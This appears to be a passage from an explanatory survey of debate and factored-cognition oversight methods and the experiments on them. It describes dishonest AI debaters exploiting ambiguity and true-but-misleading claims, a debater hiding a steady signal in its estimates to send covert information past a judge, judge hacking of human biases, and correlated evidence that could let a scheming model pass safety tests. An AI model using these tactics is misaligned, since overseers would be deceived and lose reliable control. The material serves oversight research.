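The judges' isolation explains only some of the errors. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 false rejections. The judges were also less isolated than the design suggests, because the experiment was small and some people judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this, and excluded judgments from people who said they had already seen too much.

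### What the question leaves out

Other errors in the film experiment did come from missing background. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Without the rest of the review, "kids" and "brats" suggest teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, which a reader could tell from other details in the review, such as one character's college degree.

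A worker can also understand a question perfectly and still not know what the answer is for. Suppose a city is choosing between an all-night bus and a tram that would leave for the last time at half past midnight. Someone wants to know which would be better for hospital staff who finish work at 2 a.m., so they ask one worker how long the tram would take from the hospital to the central station, and another how long the bus would take. The workers correctly answer 14 minutes and 31 minutes, and the person concludes that the tram is better, even though it would have stopped running by the time these staff finish work.

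Every local check passes here. Anyone who looks up the two journeys will confirm the times, and 14 minutes is less than 31. The first worker probably had the tram timetable open and would have mentioned the last departure if the question had included "at 2 a.m." The person asking left it out because they didn't know the tram stopped at night. People often need to know part of the answer already to write a question that a stranger can answer usefully.

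Discoveries can also get lost when workers pass their answers back up the tree. A worker who looks up the cost of an existing tunnel may read that it has flooded twice. Because the question was about cost, the worker returns only a number, and whoever is assessing the risks in another branch never hears about the floods. One engineer has said that a problem with a laser is sometimes best solved by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by realising that the customer needs something slightly different. To find such solutions, one person has to know about the hardware, the algorithm and the customer.

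The skill of asking good questions is the hardest thing to pass on. Someone working on a problem for a month keeps revising their questions as they learn, and later questions are often better because of earlier ones that led nowhere. A worker with fifteen minutes and a few subquestions can revise them only a few times. They could ask a helper which question to ask next, but the helper would need to know what they had already learned, and much of that may be a feeling that one approach is more promising than another.

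Ought expected players to discover good ways of splitting questions by playing the game repeatedly. Players did invent tactics, but many worked only in that game, and Ought's own staff found it hard to do better. Ought decided that a few people should work on strategies full-time.

### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that experience in ordinary companies should already have led people to expect such results. He called the argument deliberately one-sided and said his considered views were usually kinder.

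Companies have strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work into small independent jobs, but Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know how badly this goes. He didn't blame selfishness, because he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Wentworth's clearest example is a business owner who hires a lawyer to help write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. Even if both are honest and competent, Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer would. As in the tram example, the owner may not realise that some fact about the business matters legally, and the lawyer may not know to ask about it.

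A commenter objected that companies regularly accomplish things no individual could. Wentworth replied that a hundred people have a hundred times as many hours as one person, while factored cognition requires that nobody do a large part of the work. He added that the method fails on a project if even one subproblem can't be split by people without missing something crucial. This is a bigger problem for iterated amplification than for debate, where a person only has to check a split that the AI systems have found.

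Rohin Shah, who had debated factored cognition with Demski, replied that he had expected the relay to fail. Before anyone had played, he predicted that ten-minute turns would make one of the harder puzzles at least 50 times slower and take more than 1,500 turns. He was more hopeful about puzzles that take one person 45 minutes. The relay's failure therefore didn't change his view of larger systems, which he thought differed from companies in important ways. Copies of one model need to learn to work together only once, while a company has to train every employee. Trees of models can also be vastly larger. With two subquestions per question, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers.

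Wentworth accepted the point about training and said testing it on people should be a priority. But he saw no reason to expect size to help, since the organisations we know seem to work worse as they grow.

They also disagreed about why companies coordinate badly. Another participant, Wei Dai, pointed out that economists usually explain the inefficiency of firms by assuming that people want different things, which may not be true of copies of one model. Wentworth thought that a lack of information was at least as important. A third participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, yet they spent hours every week negotiating what everyone could do, because it was hard to know how much an outing was worth to someone else. They solved this by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection.

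If the main obstacle is that workers lack information, giving them all the same goal won't remove it. The best evidence on this would come from trees of capable models that have practised working together, but neither the relay nor the comparison with companies provides such evidence.

### Larger trees, pointers and learned splits

Ought's experiments could test only small trees, because a person had to answer every question. Ought hoped to automate much of this work, and a 2018 prototype did so for a very simple programming language. A person worked through two short expressions, splitting each into smaller questions. The system saved these steps and could then reuse them to evaluate any expression in the language. This was possible because a few fixed rules govern the language, whereas there are no such rules for interpreting a film review.

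Another remedy is to store the context where workers can find it. Ought built a web app, Mosaic, in which questions could contain pointers, which are labels that stand for stored text. A worker can pass a pointer on unread or open it to read the text. For example, the question about the tram journey could include a pointer to the hospital's shift times. But the worker has to decide whether to open it, and the label may not show why the text matters. If workers open every pointer to be safe, each of them ends up reading all the stored text.

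Models can also learn to split questions. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, then OpenAI's language model, to split questions such as how many cells there are in a certain tiny frog, which can be answered by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time. In another project, a system that split factual questions and searched the web for each part answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. A more capable model may write clearer subquestions, but it still can't include a fact that it doesn't know is relevant.

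### Separate contexts in a language model

At Anthropic in 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured what a language model loses and gains when it answers subquestions separately. They compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

- In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one continuous text and then answers.
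- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in one text.
- In factored decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers each in a separate context, without seeing the original question. It then receives all the subanswers and answers the original question.

One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model generated subquestions about what type of animal he is (a Great Dane), how big Great Danes are and how big a kangaroo's pouch is.

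The experiment also measured faithfulness, which is how well the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake into its reasoning or cuts the reasoning short, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. Another sign of unfaithful reasoning is that the model follows a user's wrong suggestion without mentioning it.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
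|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Answers that change after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |

Splitting the questions reduced accuracy very little, but answering the parts in separate contexts reduced it by about four percentage points. The model still scored slightly above the 79.7% it got when answering directly after seeing examples. On elementary science questions, however, it scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% it got with direct answers. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context. When it got no useful answer, it sometimes repeated the question instead of rewording it.

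These questions were easy to divide, since a worker can look up the size of a kangaroo's pouch without knowing anything about Scooby Doo. The loss could be larger on tasks whose parts are harder to understand alone.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, the model was most accurate if it answered the subquestions in separate contexts, without seeing the suggestion. Hiding the original question keeps out misleading information as well as useful information, and makes it harder for a worker to adjust a subanswer to fit a conclusion someone wants.

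If the final answer depends on the written steps, checking those steps tells an overseer more about how the model reached it, but an error the overseer misses is also more likely to change the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, which shares a base model with Claude 1.3, and they caution that faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's true reasoning directly.

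### How much context should each worker get?

Studies of newer AI agents suggest that dividing a task too much or too little can hurt performance. In the 2026 pilot study on sales tax, the least and most divided systems failed more often than the two in between. In the Checkers Jumping puzzle, the hardest steps needed more context than the finest division provides. These results come from a tax question and a puzzle, so they don't show how much context is best for other work.

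More context helps only if someone notices that a fact matters to a particular question and uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that most failed runs already had evidence against the error on record, but the agents rarely acted on it.

Passing on context works well when a short statement contains everything the worker needs. In the Towers of Hanoi, the position and the previous move are enough, however many moves came before. In the film experiment, Ought found that some misleading quotes could have been answered if rebuttals had been allowed about 300 characters instead of 200, which is an easy change. In other cases, the relevant details were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. One review had a paragraph describing a film's scenes that was positive as a whole, but no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality, so a few short quotes could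 hardly convey that the paragraph was positive. Splitting the argument saves less work when each judge has to read more of the review.

The time added by extra reading depends on how many people have to do it. The five-level tree with four subquestions per question has 1,365 leaf claims and combining steps, which take about 341 hours at fifteen minutes each. If a different person handles each one and first reads a three-minute briefing, the reading adds 68 hours. An hour-long briefing would add 1,365 hours, four times the original work.

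A debate needs judgments along only one path, so six people would spend six hours on the same briefing. A single judge who follows the whole path reads the briefing only once and also sees how each question arose from the one before. Judges in Irving and colleagues' version of debate usually have this advantage, but Ought's film judges did not, because each saw only one step.

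## What if the answers to subquestions depend on each other?

Workers can have all the context for their own subquestions and answer them correctly, yet the combined answer can still be wrong. Suppose a town has one spare generator and will toss a coin to decide whether the hospital or the waterworks gets it. Someone wants to know the chance that both will have backup power, and asks a different worker about each. Both workers know about the coin toss, and both correctly answer 50%. Multiplying the answers gives a 25% chance, but the true chance is zero.

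If the two sites shared a single backup line with an even chance of working, both workers would again answer 50%, but the chance that both sites have power would be 50%. So when both answers are 50%, the chance that both sites have power can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and a combining step that receives only the two numbers can't narrow that range. With 100 claims that are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

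### Assuming the earlier answers

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their physics debates. Suppose Alice, who is dishonest, says that claims A and B are both true and that together they refute Bob's answer. Bob is sure of his answer for other reasons, so he knows that A and B can't both be true, but he doesn't know which is false. If he gives each a 50% chance, he leaves out his knowledge that at least one of them is false.

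Barnes and Christiano therefore have both debaters answer each of Alice's questions assuming that her answers to the earlier ones are right. Bob now says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true. Multiplying these gives zero, as it should. The debaters also now disagree sharply about a single claim, B given A, so the debate can continue on that claim. The estimator in prover-estimator debate uses the same idea when his later probabilities depend on earlier draws.

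Debaters who state probabilities also need a different scoring system. Suppose Alice says that a claim is 99.99% likely, and Bob correctly says 98%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score the debaters by how strongly the outcome favours one set of probabilities over the other. With natural logarithms, Alice gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, when the claim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, when it is false. On average she loses about 0.09 points.

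With this remedy, the judge still settles one claim at a time, together with a short list of assumptions. In a five-level tree with four subquestions per question, Alice asks 20 subquestions along one path, so the last answer depends on at most 19 earlier ones. But explaining why B conflicts with A may take much longer. The conflict is obvious in the generator example, but when Bob knows about a conflict only because he is sure of his own answer, he may have to present his whole argument for that answer.

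Iterated amplification also allows some conditioning, because the person can use the first answer when writing the second subquestion. But workers in separate branches don't see each other's answers. If they return only numbers, the person combining them may never learn that the answers conflict.

### One word with two meanings

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could defend either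 step by choosing the meaning that made it true.

A simpler example in the same work involves counting primes. Alice says there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports her answer by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10.

| What "between 5 and 10" means | Are there two primes in that range? | Do the two counts add up to the total? |
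|---|---|---|
| Above 5, up to 10 | No, only 7 | Yes |
| From 5 to 10, including 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 counts twice |

If one judge checks the count and another checks the addition, each may choose the reading that makes Alice right. Bob could ask her what she means, but if he has already disputed one of her claims, she can choose the meaning that makes that claim true. Asking before he disputes a claim uses up some of the limited text the judge has time to read, and one answer may not remove every ambiguity. The judge can't simply rule against vague debaters, because honest debaters with 250 characters for an argument will sometimes be vague too.

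Cross-examination makes Alice answer without knowing which meaning will help her:

1. The system saves a copy of a debater immediately after each statement.
2. Later, the opponent can ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has followed since.
3. The copy replies in up to 200 characters. The opponent can ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which reply to show the judge.

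If Alice's copy says that "between" excludes 5, Bob disputes her count of two primes. If the copy says it includes 5, he disputes the addition. If different copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer doesn't need to store a separate copy of a language model, but can query the same model with earlier messages from the debate removed from its context. Human debaters need a substitute. Barnes and colleagues proposed using a teammate who has read the debate only up to the statement in question, but hadn't tested this.

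The check stays local because the judge compares a short reply with a claim or with another reply. The judge may still have to look back at earlier rounds to understand what the words refer to.

### How cross-examination reaches NEXP

The same method lets debate handle computations whose memory is too large for the judge to read. In the halving game behind the PSPACE theorem, Alice states exactly what is in the computer's memory halfway through. But if a computation has 2¹⁰⁰ steps and uses 2¹⁰⁰ bits of memory, she can only describe the halfway state vaguely. She can then mean one state if Bob disputes the first half and another if he disputes the second.

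Bob can now ask a copy of Alice saved at the start about single bits, such as the value of bit 5,000 after step 1,000,000. The copy doesn't know which half he will dispute. To stay consistent, Alice has to answer as if she had filled in a table of every bit at every step before the debate began. The table would have 2²⁰⁰ entries, but Bob can name any entry with 200 binary digits. If the table leads to a wrong result, it must contain a wrong step. Bob reaches that step in 100 rounds of halving, and the judge checks a few bits there. If Alice changes one of them, Bob shows the judge what her copy said.

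Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends debate's reach from PSPACE to NEXP. Alice's table serves as the exponentially long proof, although nobody writes it out. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) explains that a method reaches a class of problems if its answers are right when the model plays optimally, even if no person could verify them. To play optimally, Bob has to find the wrong step in a table of 2²⁰⁰ entries and know how Alice's copies will answer. Cross-examination therefore doesn't help if Bob can't find the error in an obfuscated argument.

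It may also make training unstable. Alice wants to be unpredictable to Bob, but her copies have to agree with each other, and Bob is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they can't agree on one in secret. They think a game like this has no equilibrium, or set of strategies that every player would want to keep.

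Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination or even counterarguments. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem how to add them without losing the protection against obfuscated arguments.

### True statements that mislead together

Suppose a school's exam pass rate rises from 60% one year to 80% the next, and Alice says the teaching has improved. But the school entered 100 pupils the first year and only 75 the second, leaving out 25 who were likely to fail, so 60 pupils passed each time. If the rules let Bob dispute only one of Alice's figures, he loses, because both are correct.

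Barnes and Christiano address this by adding a question to every round: given the round's questions and answers, which answer is better? Bob can choose to continue the debate on this question. He says that the pass rates don't support Alice's conclusion because the school entered fewer pupils. The dispute then narrows to the number of entries, which the judge can look up. The second expert in Ought's film experiment could not raise this kind of objection.

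The added question keeps the check fairly local. The judge has to consider several claims together, but only those from one round, and Bob can narrow the dispute again from there. Debate always needed a check of the combining step, which is whether the claims support the answer, and the new rule lets the opponent ask for it.

A debater can also mislead by splitting the problem badly. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within a misleading framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack that framework, so Barnes and colleagues had both sides present their own arguments at the same time before attacking each other's. This gives the judge another way to approach the question, but comparing the two approaches requires a broader view than checking one step.

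### Errors that occur together

A set of sound results can support a false conclusion even if nobody is dishonest. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that AI agents write ten research papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The papers make a strong case if they are independent. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

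For example, suppose each of the ten papers reports one test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. Suppose also that the new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming before the tests. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so after ten passes the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that lets a scheming model pass every test. If the theory is right, a scheming model has an independent 37.5% chance of passing each test. Its overall chance of passing any one test is still 50%, so each paper can report the same uncertainty as before. But after ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 17%, and a hundred more tests based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

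Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlations. AI agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal these correlations. For example, we can make three statements about tossing two fair coins: the first coin shows heads, the second shows heads, and the two coins differ. Any two of these statements are independent, but the three can't all be true. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do this becomes unreliable at once.

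Studies of AI judges suggest that shared errors are common. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 language models answered three sets of language-inference questions. All 32 disagreed with the human reference answer on 38 questions in the first set, 8 in the second and 4 in the third. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such question per set. Some questions may be harder than others, so the result doesn't prove that the models share particular flaws. But the majority vote beat the best single model on only one of the three sets.

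Using models from several companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A judge can also share an error with the model it is judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

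Most remedies for correlated errors require someone to look at the evidence as a whole. If an opponent points to an assumption that two papers share, the judge can check those two papers. But to confirm that no group of papers shares an assumption, someone would have to consider every group of two or more, and ten papers form 1,013 of them. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods of recursive oversight aren't suited to this. Debate, for example, usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors are related in complicated ways.

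One proposal is to draw on Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Another is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new outputs that people can read. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these outputs, and its success would show how much information the outputs had kept. A simpler option is to have an agent select the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its selection. In its agenda, AISI treats the independence of evidence as an open problem and asks whether oversight methods could themselves settle questions about it.

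### Accurate reports that carry another message

Even when a debate reaches the right verdict, a debater may use it to convey something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, correctly says it is, but she chooses evidence that also suggests the cause was neglected maintenance. The judge hasn't asked about the cause, so nobody tests that suggestion.

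Choosing between correct answers can reveal information in the same way. Suppose a warehouse company has four faulty parts, three in one building and one in another, and asks a program to find any one of them. If the program searches at random, it will return a part from the building with three faulty parts 75% of the time. Any of the four would be a correct answer, but the choice gives a clue about where most of the faults are. A program could send a stronger signal by searching one building more often.

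Holland and colleagues studied this in doubly efficient debate with random human judgments, where Bob has to tolerate small errors in Alice's estimates of how people would answer. To make the record reveal the answer to some other yes-or-no question, Alice could add a small amount, Δ, to every estimate if that answer is yes and subtract it if no.

The permitted Δ depends on K, which measures how much the final result can change when the human judgments change slightly. For K = 1, Alice can shift every estimate by almost 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, with hardly any effect on her chance of winning. But the shifts add up. Over T steps, the information in the record about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to learn. With Δ = 1/2,500, reaching that share takes about six million steps, ignoring constant factors. The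 result also assumes that the probability at every step is between 1% and 99%.

The theorem is about what someone could learn from the record. It doesn't show that the judge will notice the message or believe something false because of it. Holland and colleagues mention distorting the judge's beliefs only as a possible variant of Alice's goal. Still, the bridge example suggests how a debater could steer a judge's view of the cause even when every statement and the verdict are accurate.

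The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over a window of recent steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady shift. In the theorem for this protocol, Alice wins at least 60% of the time if she is right and makes no deliberate shifts, but less than 1% of the time if she makes a steady shift large enough for the window to detect. For K = 1, detecting a shift of 1/2,500 takes a window of about 280 steps. A shift a tenth as large takes a window 100 times as long, although Alice would then also need 100 times as many steps to send the same amount of information.

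The judge has to compare Alice's estimates with human answers throughout the window, so the check covers more than one step, but still only a small part of the debate. It detects only a steady shift. If Alice alternated between shifting her estimates up and down in a pattern her intended reader knew, the shifts would cancel out in Bob's average.

AISI's agenda describes a broader version of the problem, called exploitable search, in which a task has many acceptable answers and a system may repeatedly choose the ones that serve some other purpose. One idea is to restrict the choice by requiring the answer's text to produce a certain value when a hash function scrambles it. But a model could keep rewording its chosen answer until the text produced that value.

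## Can human judges settle the small claims they are given?

Every recursive method ends with someone settling a small claim, and most of the theorems assume that this person judges it correctly. That assumption is safer for some kinds of claims than for others.

| Kind of leaf claim | Example | How to tell whether the judge was right |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | Which version of the library does the live system run? | Consult the record |
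| Checking a calculation | Is 15 prime? | Redo it, by machine if possible |
| Judging relevance | Do higher pass rates show that the teaching improved? | Ask people who know the whole case |
| Estimating plausibility | How likely is this step in a physics argument to be right? | Compare many estimates with the facts |
| Judging value | Is a quieter tram line worth the extra cost? | See whether people agree, since there is no outside standard |

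Calculations are probably the least worrying claims, because a judge can often hand them to a program. Relevance is harder to assess, and the judges in Ought's film experiments often failed to notice missing evidence.

Those judges saw one step each. In most other experiments on debate, people read a whole exchange and then chose an answer, a task that uses several of these skills at once. We can therefore learn more from the results about debate as a whole than about any one kind of leaf claim.

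### Looking up a fact

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can verify an AI system's answer by searching the internet. The 106 participants, all UK freelancers, each worked through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first said how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes on research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

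The participants chose the right answer 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting all its answers. Half of the participants also received research suggestions written by GPT-4, and they did no better, at 73%. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

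On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as confirmation. But someone who doesn't know the law of evidence may read a contradiction without recognising it.

Answering these questions was much harder than looking up a version number, and nobody argued for the other answer. In a debate, an opponent who knew the contradicting fact could have shown it to the judge.

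### Debates about a hidden text

The best-known early experiments with human judges gave the debaters information that the judges lacked. In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The debaters and the consultant could read a text hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

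Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue over questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). Both debaters presented their arguments at the same time in each of several rounds, and in one version the judge could ask questions between rounds. Human judges did better than model judges in every format. Judges also reached more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging for a method that trains debaters to win. However, the debaters became persuasive by writing 16 versions of an argument and using the best, which tests a judge's weaknesses much less than long training would.

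In both studies the judges weighed a whole exchange about one question. They also had little reason to hold strong opinions about a story they hadn't read.

### Debates about claims people already have views on

Two later studies chose subjects on which the judges' existing beliefs could mislead them.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Half the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. One copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. They debated for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy.

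*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. In the main experiment, each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters' advantage lay in their knowledge and skill at arguing, since they had no text that was hidden from the participants.

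| Study | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a judge who is right 58% or 70% of the time is still far from reliable. Judges in the second study would have scored 50% by guessing at random.

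The consultancies in the COVID-19 study also show how persuasive a single AI system can be. Judges who began with the right answer abandoned it in about half of the 140 sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong one. Consultants arguing for the right answer did better, winning over about three quarters of the judges who began with the wrong one. In the debates, where one side always argued for the right answer, only about 12% to 20% of judges who began with the right answer abandoned it, depending on how confident they had been.

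But consultancy is easy to beat, because the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A capable model that chooses its own answer is usually right on questions like these, so a judge can do well by trusting it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten this stronger alternative with a leading model.

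None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here recruited judges for their subject expertise. Specialists might do much better on the same claims, but the developers who most need these methods will want to use them on questions that specialists also find hard.

### How much a judge's confidence is worth

To estimate how plausible a claim is, judges need to know how sure they should be. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, only 28% of judgments after a debate were made with at least 85% confidence. Those judgments were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. Confident judges were therefore right more often, but they were still overconfident.

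Judges in the COVID-19 debates were overconfident too, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50%, which conveys no information, scores 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancy and slightly better after debate. Even after debate, they would have done better by always saying 70%, which would have scored about 0.21.

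This is a problem for arguments like those in the physics debates, where the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf claim. These results give no evidence that lay judges can tell 99% certainty from 96%.

### Changing the wording but not the evidence

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far rhetoric alone can move a verdict. They built 68 debates from four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, each in three speeches. In 64 of the debates, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment:

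- placing certain information early, so that it would dominate what followed
- making the argument longer
- using logical fallacies
- using technical or professional-sounding language

The story's evidence stayed the same, and each device appeared on the truthful side as often as on the false one. 369 participants each judged one debate, and the rewriting moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The effects of the individual devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the groups were too small to establish any one of them.

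The average probably overstates the effect of such devices in an ordinary debate, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. They also instructed the debaters to use the devices, so the study doesn't show whether debaters would learn to use them in training.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may explain the difference, but each story always used the same order, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

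Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a device. Of those who did, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. A rule that narrows the dispute to one piece of evidence might therefore protect judges, but everyone in this study weighed a complete case.

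### Random and systematic error

A judge makes a random error when they misread a number they would usually read correctly. An error is systematic if the same judge would make it again and other judges would probably make it too. An average error rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose judges are wrong about 10% of leaf claims. If the errors are random, each judgment has a 10% chance of being wrong, whichever claim it is about. If the errors are systematic, all judges are wrong about the same 10% of claims and right about the rest.

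| Chance of a wrong verdict | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, on a claim chosen at random | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of five judges, on a claim chosen at random | 0.9% | 10% |
| Majority of five judges, when a dishonest debater chooses among 20 claims | 0.9% | 88% |

The last figure is the chance that at least one of the 20 claims is of the kind judges get wrong, assuming the debater can recognise it. The debater can learn to do so without a theory of human psychology, because training rewards whatever wins. If steering disputes towards a certain kind of claim wins more often, the debater will learn to do it. This is judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting their weaknesses instead of being correct.

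Carro and colleagues found some benefit from combining individual verdicts into group decisions by vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65%. Talking the debate over in small groups did not improve accuracy, with judges right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it.

These judges began with different beliefs, so some of their errors could cancel out. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that diverse juries may reduce judge hacking for this reason, while judges who share a bias will reach the wrong verdict however many there are. The researchers assigned the statements that debaters defended in the experiments, so the results describe average claims and not the ones a debater would pick to fool a jury.

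Other proposals would make each judge better. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists and explicit scoring criteria from courts and competitive debating. Bowkis and colleagues mention careful selection and training of judges, better interfaces, and the Delphi method, a structured way for a group of experts to reach a judgment. They expect none of this to be enough by itself, because human judgment has limits that training can't remove.

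### Letting an opponent overrule the judge

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has proposed changing the rules of debate so that a dishonest debater can't win by relying on a few human errors. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists causes of systematic error, including prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots. If researchers know where an error occurs, they may be able to correct it directly. The institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* deals with errors whose locations are unknown. It assumes only that people are wrong about at most a small share, ε, of questions.

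Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the possible questions to the judge and replace their answers with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

In the earlier example, Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and a majority is enough. If Bob may overrule 10% of the answers about these papers, he can remove nine of her 66, which leaves her with 57. If he may overrule 20%, he can remove 19, so she has only 47 and loses the debate. An argument that needs all 99 of its steps fails if Bob may overrule even one answer. The rule thus protects against systematic error, but it excludes fragile arguments, as the protocols that require stability do.

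The proposal relies on the share of questions that people answer correctly, but it leaves open which questions count. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet but wrong about most of the strange, rare questions that trained debaters could lead them to. Researchers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer enough of them correctly.

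Letting Bob overrule the judge on a share of all possible questions also gives him too much power. A commenter illustrated this with a debate about whether a computer program ever stops. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one of them. Alice would then lose even if she was right, unless she could prove her answer without the judge.

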